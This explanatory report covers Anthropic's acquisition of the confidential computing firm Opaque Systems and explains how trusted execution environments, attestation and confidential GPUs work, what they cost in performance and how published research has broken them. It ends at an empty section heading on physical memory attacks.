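# Anthropic's acquisition of Opaque, the confidential computing company

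## What was announced, and who the two companies are

In October 2026 Opaque Systems announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had acquired it. Neither company disclosed a price. Opaque is a San Francisco software company that grew out of a computer science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It sells a platform for running AI on sensitive data, such as bank or health records. The platform uses confidential computing, in which hardware hides data from the computer's operator while the computer is processing it.

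Anthropic is much larger than Opaque. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it sells access to Claude to consumers, businesses and software developers. Many of its recent products are agents, which are AI models that can use tools to take actions, such as querying a database, as well as answer questions. Access to more of a bank's data makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the bank's security staff more reluctant to allow it. Opaque sold to companies with this problem. Pulse 2.0's *OPAQUE*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, describes infrastructure that enforces a customer's policies while an AI workload runs and that produces evidence of what happened.

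### The announcement

Raluca Ada Popa, one of Opaque's founders, broke the news in a social media post, writing that Anthropic was acquiring the company she had founded with students and a colleague from Berkeley. The Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reported it on 13 October 2026 at 23:23 Bucharest time, early afternoon in California (Dima, 2026, *Achiziție strategică cu rădăcini în România*). Romanian outlets took an early interest because Popa and another founder, Ion Stoica, come from Romania.

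Opaque published its own notice, and the passages relayed by the Romanian press mostly describe the company's history. In Dima's excerpt, the company takes credit for building a business out of university research, helping to establish "confidential AI" as a field, and turning verifiable AI from an idea into working technology. According to Tătaru (2026), in *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*, the notice traces the company to a research project that set out ten years earlier to let organisations use their most sensitive data while keeping it private even during use, which many people thought impossible. The company later moved from confidential AI towards verification, meaning systems that let organisations check for themselves how their AI models and agents behave.

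The sources give less information about Anthropic's side. Dima's opening line states that Anthropic announced the purchase, but the statements quoted below it come from Popa and from Opaque's notice. Popa cannot speak for Anthropic, since she works for Google DeepMind, a competitor. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (14 October 2026) gives the clearest account of Anthropic's purpose, reporting that Anthropic intends to use Opaque's confidential computing to make agents' workflows more secure. LeMagIT adds "why not" homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but this seems to be more the outlet's own speculation than Anthropic's plan.

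Tătaru reports that the financial details are not public. The closest available figure is Opaque's valuation of about $300 million in a February 2026 funding round, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic paid. Such a valuation is based on the price of a small stake, often one with special protections, and the whole company could have sold for much more or less eight months later.

It is also unclear whether the deal was complete in mid-October or only agreed. Tătaru writes of an agreement to buy, and Dima's headline uses the future tense. In Romania Insider's report, *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* (2026), Opaque announces that the acquisition has already happened. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026), published in the trade publication SecurityWeek on 19 October, also treats the deal as done. Companies often sign a deal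 weeks before completing it, because shareholders and sometimes regulators must approve it first, though a small private deal can be signed and completed on the same day. October 2026 is therefore a safe date for the announcement but a less certain one for the change of ownership.

### What kind of deal it was

Most of the coverage uses the word "acquisition", but a Japanese account from the following week, *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), reports that Anthropic is taking in Opaque's team while Opaque itself moves towards ending its business. Its title mentions Anthropic gaining Opaque's "technology and talent", but not the company itself.

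Journalists use "acquisition" loosely, and the word can cover several different transactions. In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders and becomes the owner of the company, including its code, patents, debts and contracts, so customers' existing contracts continue. In an asset purchase, the buyer pays the company for chosen assets, usually source code and patents. The old shareholders still own the company, which keeps the sale money and whatever the buyer did not want, which may include the customers. It often then pays its creditors, distributes what remains and dissolves.

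A buyer can also hire the staff, which is known in Silicon Valley as an "acquihire". The employees sign new contracts and the old company keeps its code, though the buyer can pay for a licence to use it. Deals that combine hiring with an asset purchase or a licence are common, because software is worth much less without the people who understand it.

Anthropic appears to have acquired Opaque's technology as well as hiring its staff. 三村's title lists technology alongside talent, and LeMagIT's headline likewise describes Anthropic absorbing both the technologies and the teams. The evidence also suggests that Opaque will not continue as a separate vendor under its new owner. The evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic bought Opaque's shares or bought its assets and hired its staff. The description of Opaque as "moving to end its business" fits both, since an asset purchase can leave behind a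 shell company, and a buyer that owns all the shares can shut the business down just as easily. Anthropic had done something close to that five months earlier with another supplier, Stainless.

The most defensible description is therefore that Anthropic obtained Opaque's technology and team, and that Opaque's business as an independent seller is ending. Opaque and Popa called this an "acquisition", which is a fair word in ordinary speech but doesn't establish who owns the shares.

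The legal form of the deal still matters because it affects what Opaque's investors now own. One of them is the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi state body. If Anthropic bought the shares for cash, the council has sold its stake and has no further connection. If Anthropic paid partly in its own stock, Opaque's shareholders could have become shareholders in Anthropic. If Anthropic bought only assets, those shareholders still own Opaque, which would now hold little besides cash.

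### What happens to customers

For companies that had built on Opaque's platform, 三村's report contains the main news: the business is on its way to closing. The same report deals with the continuation of Opaque's open-source work, which is a different thing from the commercial platform. Dima lists the projects for which Opaque had become known in the security of agents and models:

- AgenTrust
- Agent Governance Toolkit
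- TRACE
- Confidential MCP, whose name refers to the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's protocol for connecting AI models to tools and data
- Weight Custody Manifest, whose name refers to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model (whoever copies them has the model)

Customers can keep running open source code after the company behind it has gone, and other firms can maintain it, but a commercial platform offers no such fallback. Security software also becomes less secure without a maintainer to fix the new flaws that researchers find. A bank that relied on Opaque's platform will probably want a replacement well before the old software stops working.

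Anthropic's other purchases give some idea of what to expect, and Stainless is the closest parallel. It made tools that generate software development kits, the libraries programmers use to call an online service from their own code. Anthropic (2026) announced the acquisition on 18 May and said that Stainless had generated every official Anthropic kit since the earliest days of its programming interface. Hundreds of other companies relied on the same tools, but IT Brief Australia reported that Stainless is winding down its hosted products, including the generator those companies used, as it joins Anthropic. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, spoke of bringing in the team to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools.

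The Stainless deal closely resembles the Opaque one. In both, Anthropic bought a small infrastructure supplier it already dealt with, and outside customers lose a product while the staff go to work on Claude. The Stainless deal also mostly resolves the apparent conflict between SecurityWeek's account and the Japanese one, because Anthropic called that deal an acquisition even though the product closed.

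Anthropic has also bought other companies for what they can add to its own products, though less detail is available about these deals. Palazzolo, citing a single unnamed source, reports in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* that Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up, then less than a year old, for roughly $400 million. Coefficient had been developing a platform for biotech tasks such as planning drug research, and its team was to join Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences group. Anthropic also bought Vercept, whose product, Vy, was an agent that could operate a remote MacBook. OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept* covers that deal and mentions the earlier purchase of Bun, which Anthropic made to help scale Claude Code, its programming tool. Nothing in these cases suggests that Anthropic wants to run a portfolio of separate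 businesses, so Opaque's customers would be unwise to count on Opaque remaining separate.

### Opaque before the sale

Tătaru names five founders: Popa, Stoica, Rishabh Poddar, Chester Leung and Wenting Zheng. Popa is an associate professor at Berkeley who works on applied cryptography, including its uses in medicine and banking. Stoica, who also teaches at Berkeley, is known for turning research into companies, the largest of which is the data company Databricks. In her post, Popa mentions "students and a colleague", so Poddar, Leung and Zheng were presumably the students. All five worked around RISELab, a Berkeley laboratory that produced a 2017 research system also called Opaque.

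Two articles about the same transaction give different founding years for Opaque. Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII* gives 2019, while SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026) gives 2021. The later date has better support, because Popa's LinkedIn profile, as reported by Tătaru, gives January 2021 as the date she founded Opaque Systems. The "ten years" in the October coverage refers to the research, not the company, although Dima conflates the two.

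Popa was Opaque's president until December 2024. She had joined Google DeepMind a month earlier and now leads security work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. This affects any estimate of what Anthropic gained, because the founder featured most prominently in much of the coverage was no longer running Opaque and had a senior job at a rival.

Opaque Systems appointed Fulkerson chief executive in October 2023 and gave him the task of leading its sales and marketing strategy. He came from the software company ServiceNow, where he had launched and managed a product line called ServiceNow Impact. ServiceNow was later among Opaque's customers.

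In February 2026 Opaque raised $24 million in a Series B round, typically a start-up's second large round of venture capital. Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI* puts the total raised at $55.5 million, so Opaque had raised about $31.5 million before this round. If the $300 million valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors in the round received about 8% of the company. One of them was the Advanced Technology Research Council, a state body. In May, Opaque bought a set of cryptographic technologies from the council's applied research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute.

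Opaque was very small for its valuation. Built In LA's *Opaque System*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists 17 employees. Such profiles go out of date, and the real number in October may have been higher. But if the figure is roughly right, most of what Anthropic could buy was code and a small team, which again fits a deal for technology and talent.

Anthropic already knew Opaque. In a May 2026 press release, which ITWeb Africa carried, Opaque listed Anthropic as a customer alongside ServiceNow, Accenture and Encore Capital. An Opaque job advertisement lists the same four companies more loosely as "customers and partners", so Anthropic may have been paying for Opaque's software, supplying models that ran on it, or both. Either way, Anthropic had some chance to see the product in use before the acquisition.

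### The problem Opaque worked on

In computer security, data has three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a program. Data at rest and in transit can be encrypted well with little overhead. Data in use is harder to protect, as an ordinary request to an AI model shows.

Suppose a bank employee asks a model in a cloud data centre to summarise a loan file. The file is encrypted on the bank's disk, so a thief who takes the disk can't read it. When the employee sends the file, the bank's computer and the server first agree on a secret key to encrypt it in transit, so anyone tapping the line can't read it either.

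The server then has to decrypt the loan file, because a model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, and multiplying numbers encrypted in the ordinary way produces garbage. The readable text stays in memory while the model works, along with the intermediate results and the half-written answer. For those seconds, someone with access to the server's memory could read the file.

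The operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs. A cloud data centre usually also has a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, and it can read every customer's memory. An administrator who controls either layer has the same access, as does an intruder who steals an administrator's password. Encrypting the memory does not help if the operating system holds the key. The bank can ask the cloud company for a contract that forbids looking, as most banks do, but a contract does not make looking impossible.

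Confidential computing tries to prevent the rest of a computer from reading data while it is being processed. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read. A loan file, for example, arrives encrypted, the TEE decrypts it inside its own boundary, and the hypervisor has access only to ciphertext. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, describes Opaque's platform as running analytics and machine learning "on encrypted data". This common shorthand is slightly misleading, because the processor works on readable data inside a TEE, and the data's protection depends on how well the hardware guards the boundary. Homomorphic encryption does compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is still too slow for most work with large models.

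The release that ITWeb Africa carried gives some idea of who would pay for this. It mentions banks that train fraud models across several jurisdictions, defence contractors that adapt models to classified intelligence, and software vendors whose AI features touch their customers' data. Each has data that would make a model more useful, and a legal or commercial reason not to let a cloud operator see it.

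Asking a model one question reveals one document, but an agent working for an hour may load hundreds of records into memory, and it often holds passwords or access tokens for the systems it queries. The model's owner is also at risk, because the weights are in the same memory as the customer's data. If a developer runs its model in a data centre that belongs to a customer, a cloud company or a foreign government, the operator could copy the weights unless the hardware prevents it.

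## How hardware protects data in use and proves what is running

A TEE's protection starts in the memory controller, the part of a processor that moves data to and from the memory chips. One example is SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes starting with the hardware. Intel's TDX has much the same structure under different names.

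### Encrypted memory and access checks

When a confidential virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip generates a random encryption key and loads it into the memory controller. It never gives the key to the hypervisor. The controller then encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. Data inside the processor stays readable because encrypting it would be too slow. But when the virtual machine pauses, the hardware encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, since they hold whatever the program was working on.

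Encryption alone leaves the hypervisor with a lot of power, because the hypervisor still controls which physical block of memory is mapped to each address the virtual machine uses. Suppose a hospital's program keeps a list of patients who have refused to let researchers use their records. A hostile hypervisor could save the encrypted list before a new name is added, then restore that copy afterwards. The program would decrypt the old list without any error and use it.

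SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the page's address within that machine, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor blocks the hypervisor's writes to a page that a virtual machine owns, so the hypervisor would first have to reassign the page. Reassigning it clears the "accepted" mark, which only the virtual machine can set again. The next time the program reads the list, the processor raises an error. The virtual machine's software should then shut down, because accepting the page a second time would remove the protection.

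The cloud operator can still pause the virtual machine or switch it off, and SEV-SNP is not designed to prevent that. Disks and networks are outside the protected memory, so the software has to encrypt data before sending it to either.

### Measuring the software

These protections are of little use to a customer who can't tell whether they are switched on, or which program they are protecting. The security processor therefore computes a measurement while it loads the virtual machine's first pages into memory. For each page, it calculates

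new value = hash(old value, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

The hash function, SHA-384, turns an input of any length into 384 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same result. Each step includes the previous step's hash, so altering a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final measurement.

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up settings, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. It does not cover what the machine loads later from a disk or a network, which for an AI system usually includes the model. To cover those parts, the measured software has to check or measure each new component before running it. Intel TDX provides registers for this. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds,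 describes one register for the initial state and four more that the firmware can extend while the machine runs.

Systems differ in how much of the software stack they measure. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, and only the highest includes system services and the application. A customer told that a machine is "attested" would therefore need to ask which layers the measurements cover.

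### One process or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single program and leaves the operating system outside the protected area. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models under both SGX and TDX and compared the work involved. SGX originally required developers to divide a program by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Gramine, a thin layer between the program and the operating system, removes most of that work, but it doesn't fully support every system call, and the team had trouble with complex workloads.

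TDX and SEV-SNP protect a complete virtual machine with ordinary Linux inside, so existing AI software runs without changes. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) defines as the part of a system that users must assume is trustworthy for the TEE to work. With SGX, this base contains the chip, its firmware, the application and perhaps a layer such as Gramine. A confidential virtual machine adds a whole operating system and its services, any of which may have a flaw.

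Chrapek and colleagues found little difference in speed between SGX and TDX. SGX reduced the amount of text the models produced per second by 4.8–6.2%, and TDX reduced it by 5.5–10.7%. Part of the TDX reduction is the normal overhead of running a virtual machine. For most AI workloads, the convenience of TDX probably matters more than the few percentage points of speed it gives up to SGX.

According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), TDX attestation depends on two small SGX programs that Intel supplies, so a customer who chooses TDX still relies on SGX.

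Both designs remove the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators from the trusted computing base. The chip maker stays in it, because a flaw in its silicon, firmware or handling of keys could break every guarantee. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. The customer also still has to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically, and in most clouds this is the same company whose hypervisor and administrators the design excludes.

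### How a hospital would check a machine

Suppose a hospital wants a program on a cloud machine to analyse its patient records. It has encrypted and uploaded the records but kept the decryption key. The hospital can use attestation to decide whether to release that key.

The hospital first needs to know what measurement to expect. It reviews the program, builds the virtual machine's image and calculates the measurement that an AMD chip should produce for it. The build has to come out identical byte for byte every time, because even a timestamp left by a compiler would change the result. The exchange then runs as follows:

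1. The hospital sends the machine a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
2. The software in the TEE generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
3. The software hashes the nonce and the public key together and passes the result to the chip's security processor.
4. The security processor puts this hash into a report, alongside the measurement, the firmware versions and the virtual machine's settings. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacturing.
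5. The hospital receives the report and the public key. It checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with AMD's root certificate, and checks that AMD has not revoked any of them.
6. The hospital compares the measurement with the one it calculated. It also checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the hash matches its nonce and the public key it received.
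7. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records' decryption key with the public key and sends it. Only the TEE can open it.

Intel's procedure is similar. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes a signed report, which Intel calls a quote, that the customer checks before releasing secrets or opening a secure connection.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Suppose an attacker broke into the approved software last month and copied its private key. The TEE that ran the software no longer exists, but its report still has a valid signature and the right measurement. If the hospital did not require a new random number in each report, the attacker could resend the old one and use the stolen key to decrypt the hospital's reply.

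The signed report has to include the public key because the hospital will use that key to encrypt the secret it sends back. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run the approved software in a genuine TEE, obtain a valid and fresh report, and attach its own public key. The hospital would then encrypt the records' key in a form the operator could read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for attestation: the signature, the measurement and the freshness of the nonce. These checks establish that approved software is running in a genuine TEE, but not who can read the hospital's reply.

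A machine can also mount a relay attack, passing off another machine's report as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a defence in which two pieces of protected software must derive the same secret key, which they can do only on the same machine. One encrypts a nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, so a report relayed from another machine fails the test. In the hospital's case, the key binding already stops the relaying machine from reading the secret. But the secret could still end up on a different machine from the one the hospital thought it was using, which matters if the hospital trusts one data centre more than another.

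If the hospital didn't compare the measurements, the signature would do almost nothing to protect its records. An operator could load a program that copies every record to the operator's own disk, and the hardware would encrypt that program's memory and sign its measurement just as it does for the approved program.

Keeping a list of approved measurements is laborious when software changes every week. SEV-SNP lets a software owner sign the expected measurement before launch, and the chip will not start anything else under that signature. The hospital can check whose key authorised the launch and accept any version from that signer. This is less work, but the hospital must trust the signer's judgement about every future version.

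Many customers leave the checking to an attestation service. In a sales presentation, Opaque Systems (2026) showed a sample attestation document that Microsoft's attestation service had issued for an AMD machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer who accepts such a document without checking AMD's signature puts Microsoft back into the trusted computing base, although confidential computing is meant to keep the cloud operator out.

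### Adding the GPU

Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and sit outside the CPU's protection. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. This mode also depends on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the CPU must support Intel TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably SEV-SNP.

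Nvidia has published only part of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the rest from observations of an H100. When the system starts, the Nvidia driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds and directions of traffic. The GPU also turns on a firewall that blocks the host computer from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers.

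Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4 million register positions from the host. Turning on confidential mode cut the share that returned a value other than zero or an error code from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. The firewall works, but Nvidia has not fully documented what the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

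The GPU has its own attestation. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each chip, and a chain of five certificates connects the GPU's signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. Software inside the confidential virtual machine requests a signed report of measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, then compares them with Nvidia's published reference values. The process for a single GPU is the same on Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

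The hospital can rely on this check if the CPU's attestation covers the software that performs it. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential machines, therefore treats the CPU as the anchor of trust and adds the GPU's evidence to one combined report. Nvidia offers a service that checks both sets of evidence before a customer releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this step typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The hospital now has to trust Nvidia as well as AMD or Intel.

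The two generations differ in how they protect the GPU's memory. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 doesn't encrypt it, relying instead on the firewall and the difficulty of probing memory packaged with the processor. They expected Blackwell to close this gap, with some loss of speed.

### Why the connection costs time

A GPU normally copies data straight from the computer's memory, but it can't do this with a confidential virtual machine because only the CPU can decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data with one of the keys it shares with the GPU and places it in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way.

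*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows Nvidia's B200. In one test, transfers to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. Large transfers to a single GPU reached about 10 gigabytes per second in another test, but extra threads did not help because only one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. A command to start work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, which adds up when a model needs well over a hundred such commands to produce the next piece of text.

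A newer standard, TDISP, lets the confidential virtual machine treat the GPU as part of its own protected area, with hardware encrypting the link. This would make the bounce buffer unnecessary. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP, and the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

A simple formula shows when slow transfers matter:

slowdown = (compute + k × transfer) / (compute + transfer)

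Here, compute and transfer are the times a job normally spends on each, and k is how many times slower the transfers become. If transfers normally take 2% of the time and become four times slower, the slowdown is (98 + 4 × 2) / 100 = 1.06, so the job takes 6% longer. If they normally take 20% of the time, the slowdown is (80 + 4 × 20) / 100 = 1.6, so the job takes 60% longer. Throughput falls by a smaller percentage, because a job that takes 1.6 times as long gets 62.5% as much done per hour, a drop of 37.5%.

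The formula assumes that the GPU computes and transfers in turn. In practice, good software copies one result while the GPU works on the next, so the transfer adds almost no time. Confidential mode can force the GPU to wait for the copy to finish, which adds the full transfer time to the total.

### Measured overheads for language models

In confidential mode, current hardware loses only a few percent of its throughput when engineers have tuned the software for that mode, but it can lose more than a third when they haven't. Asad and Grunseid measured both cases on the B200. Nvidia published its own results for the B300, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports results for an older H100 rented from Google Cloud. The table shows throughput loss relative to the same hardware with confidential mode off. Input and output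 lengths are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
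| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
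| NVIDIA | B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential figure. Dividing by the ordinary figure gives the 15% and 17.5% above. They also found that the larger model reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode, compared with 1.01 in ordinary mode. They recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. Their study doesn't show which part of the system caused the loss, so it is unclear why their figures are so much higher than those of Chrapek and colleagues on the same type of GPU. Older H100 benchmarks, such as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), are now mainly of historical interest.

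The large loss on a single B200 came from the waiting described above. With standard software, the GPU stood idle while each new token was copied back to the CPU. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. This measurement supports the explanation, but the two single-B200 rows in the table are not a strict before-and-after comparison because they use different models.

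Systems with several GPUs must also encrypt the traffic between them, and software changes can't remove the resulting slowdown. It occurs mostly while the model reads the prompt, so it matters less when the answer is long. On eight B200s, performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and by about 1–4% for answers of 2,048. Agents that exchange many short messages with their tools may therefore slow down by more than the headline figures. Training also involves a lot of traffic between GPUs, and took 11–13% longer in the better configurations.

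The overhead also depends on batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the overhead on an H200 is high for small batches and short inputs, and shrinks as both grow and computing takes up more of the time.

The most favourable results come from organisations with an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation tools, and Nvidia sells the GPUs. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen throughput results in its table reach that level. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises near-native speed across a whole rack of its newer Rubin GPUs but gives no measurements.

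### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies software but does not show whether it handles data safely. If the hospital approves a program that writes patients' names into an error log and sends the log to an outside company, every check will pass and the names will still leak. This is a realistic mistake. Opaque Systems warned in its presentation that companies' monitoring tools record every AI prompt by default.

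The launch measurement also records only the virtual machine's initial state. Asad and colleagues point out that it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the running system. Data can leak through timing or memory access patterns even when the encryption works as intended.

Commercial AI vendors rarely show customers their code, so a hospital that uses their software can't build it to calculate the expected measurement and has to accept the vendor's figure. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this dependence. One TEE compiles the secret source code and certifies the finished program's measurement. Another runs automated security tests on the same source code and certifies the results. The hospital can then confirm that the test results apply to the program running on its data, without seeing the code.

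The hospital would learn only what those tests can detect. It would also learn little about an AI model from tests of source code, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A measurement of the weights can prove that the hospital is using the exact model it approved, but the model may still give a wrong diagnosis or reveal one patient's details in an answer about another.

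## How TEEs have been broken

The hospital's checks are reliable only if the chip keeps its keys secret and keeps the host out of protected memory. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly broken both protections, using either software alone or a cheap device and a few minutes of physical access to the server. Chip makers usually patch the software attacks but mostly decline to patch the physical ones, saying they never promised to stop them.

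### Which attackers the chip makers promise to stop

The usual threat model gives the attacker a lot of power. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, assume someone who fully controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, can replace the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and can install older versions of the chip's own firmware. A dishonest cloud company can do all of this, and so can an intruder who gets deep enough into its systems.

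In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, a post on Intel's website, Valamehr (2026) similarly describes the goal of TDX as protecting sensitive workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders".

Physical attacks are the main kind that TEE makers exclude from their threat models. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's model does not cover an attacker who taps the memory bus (the wires between the processor and its memory), disturbs the chip's voltage or opens its package. It therefore covers a malicious cloud company employee who attacks through software, but not one who tampers with the server hardware. The makers also rely on the developers of the software inside the TEE to prevent many leaks through timing and memory access patterns.

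### Side channels and speculative execution

A side channel reveals data through a side effect of computing, such as how long an operation takes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs share. An attacker can fill part of the cache, let the hospital's program run, and then time its own reads to find out which of its entries the program displaced. This reveals which addresses the program used, but not what they held. But if the program looks up each patient's diagnosis in a table, the address alone reveals it.

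Speculative execution made the problem worse. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used these traces to read the memory of SGX programs, including the one that held Intel's attestation keys. Intel changed its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, to clear the cache when a program leaves its TEE. It also replaced the keys and fixed the flaw in later chips.

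Two more attacks on SGX followed in 2020. Plundervolt used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until protected programs made calculation errors that exposed their secrets. Intel issued an update that locks the control. Load Value Injection fed the attacker's data into a TEE's speculative execution. Developers could block it by making the processor wait at risky points, but this slowed some programs severely. In 2021, VoltPillager got around the Plundervolt fix by changing the voltage with a device attached to the motherboard.

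Intel intends to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TDX has side channels too. In 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google published TDXRay, a set of techniques that let a malicious host trace the memory accesses of a TDX virtual machine and infer sensitive data. Intel's security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), leaves the defence to software inside the TEE, which should follow Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known behaviour outside AMD's threat model. Developers who want to stop such leaks have to use oblivious algorithms, whose memory access patterns do not depend on the data.

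AMD patched a leak called Skyfall, which researchers made public in November 2026. AMD processors predict where data sits in the cache by using a short hash of its address. As *SKYFALL* explains, two addresses can share a hash, so an attacker's read can briefly pick up someone else's data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can exploit this. The hypervisor makes a confidential virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache, and then reads that state.

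The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way. It had altered the virtual machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which made the test easier than a real attack. The team argues that a real attacker could use an existing technique to run the machine one step at a time until the key appears.

### Attacks on the chip's start-up

Side channels usually leak a little data at a time, but an attack on the chip's start-up can switch off the protection altogether. Researchers from ETH Zurich have found several such attacks on SEV-SNP, most recently Mior, also from November 2026.

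AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of page owners when the server starts. The Mior team changed the routing inside the chip so that some of these writes went to the memory of a graphics card the team controlled. The card could return the expected values if the security processor read them back, so start-up finished without an error even though part of the real table was still blank.

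The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. The team turned on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and used AMD's debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. According to The Hacker News, this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. A hospital that checked the malicious machine would have received a genuine signature and the right measurement.

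XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack software-only because it doesn't require tampering with the memory bus. The attack does require control of the BIOS, which the researchers modified for their test. An ordinary administrator may not have that control, but the company that owns the server does, and AMD's threat model explicitly covers a malicious BIOS. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, the newest AMD generation in these studies, and consider the two previous generations potentially vulnerable.

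ETH Zurich researchers had disclosed a related attack, Fabricked, in April. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it also gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, an advisory on a routing flaw of this type, rates its severity at only 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense for ordinary servers, but customers buy confidential computing to keep out the people who have those privileges.

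### Physical attacks on memory

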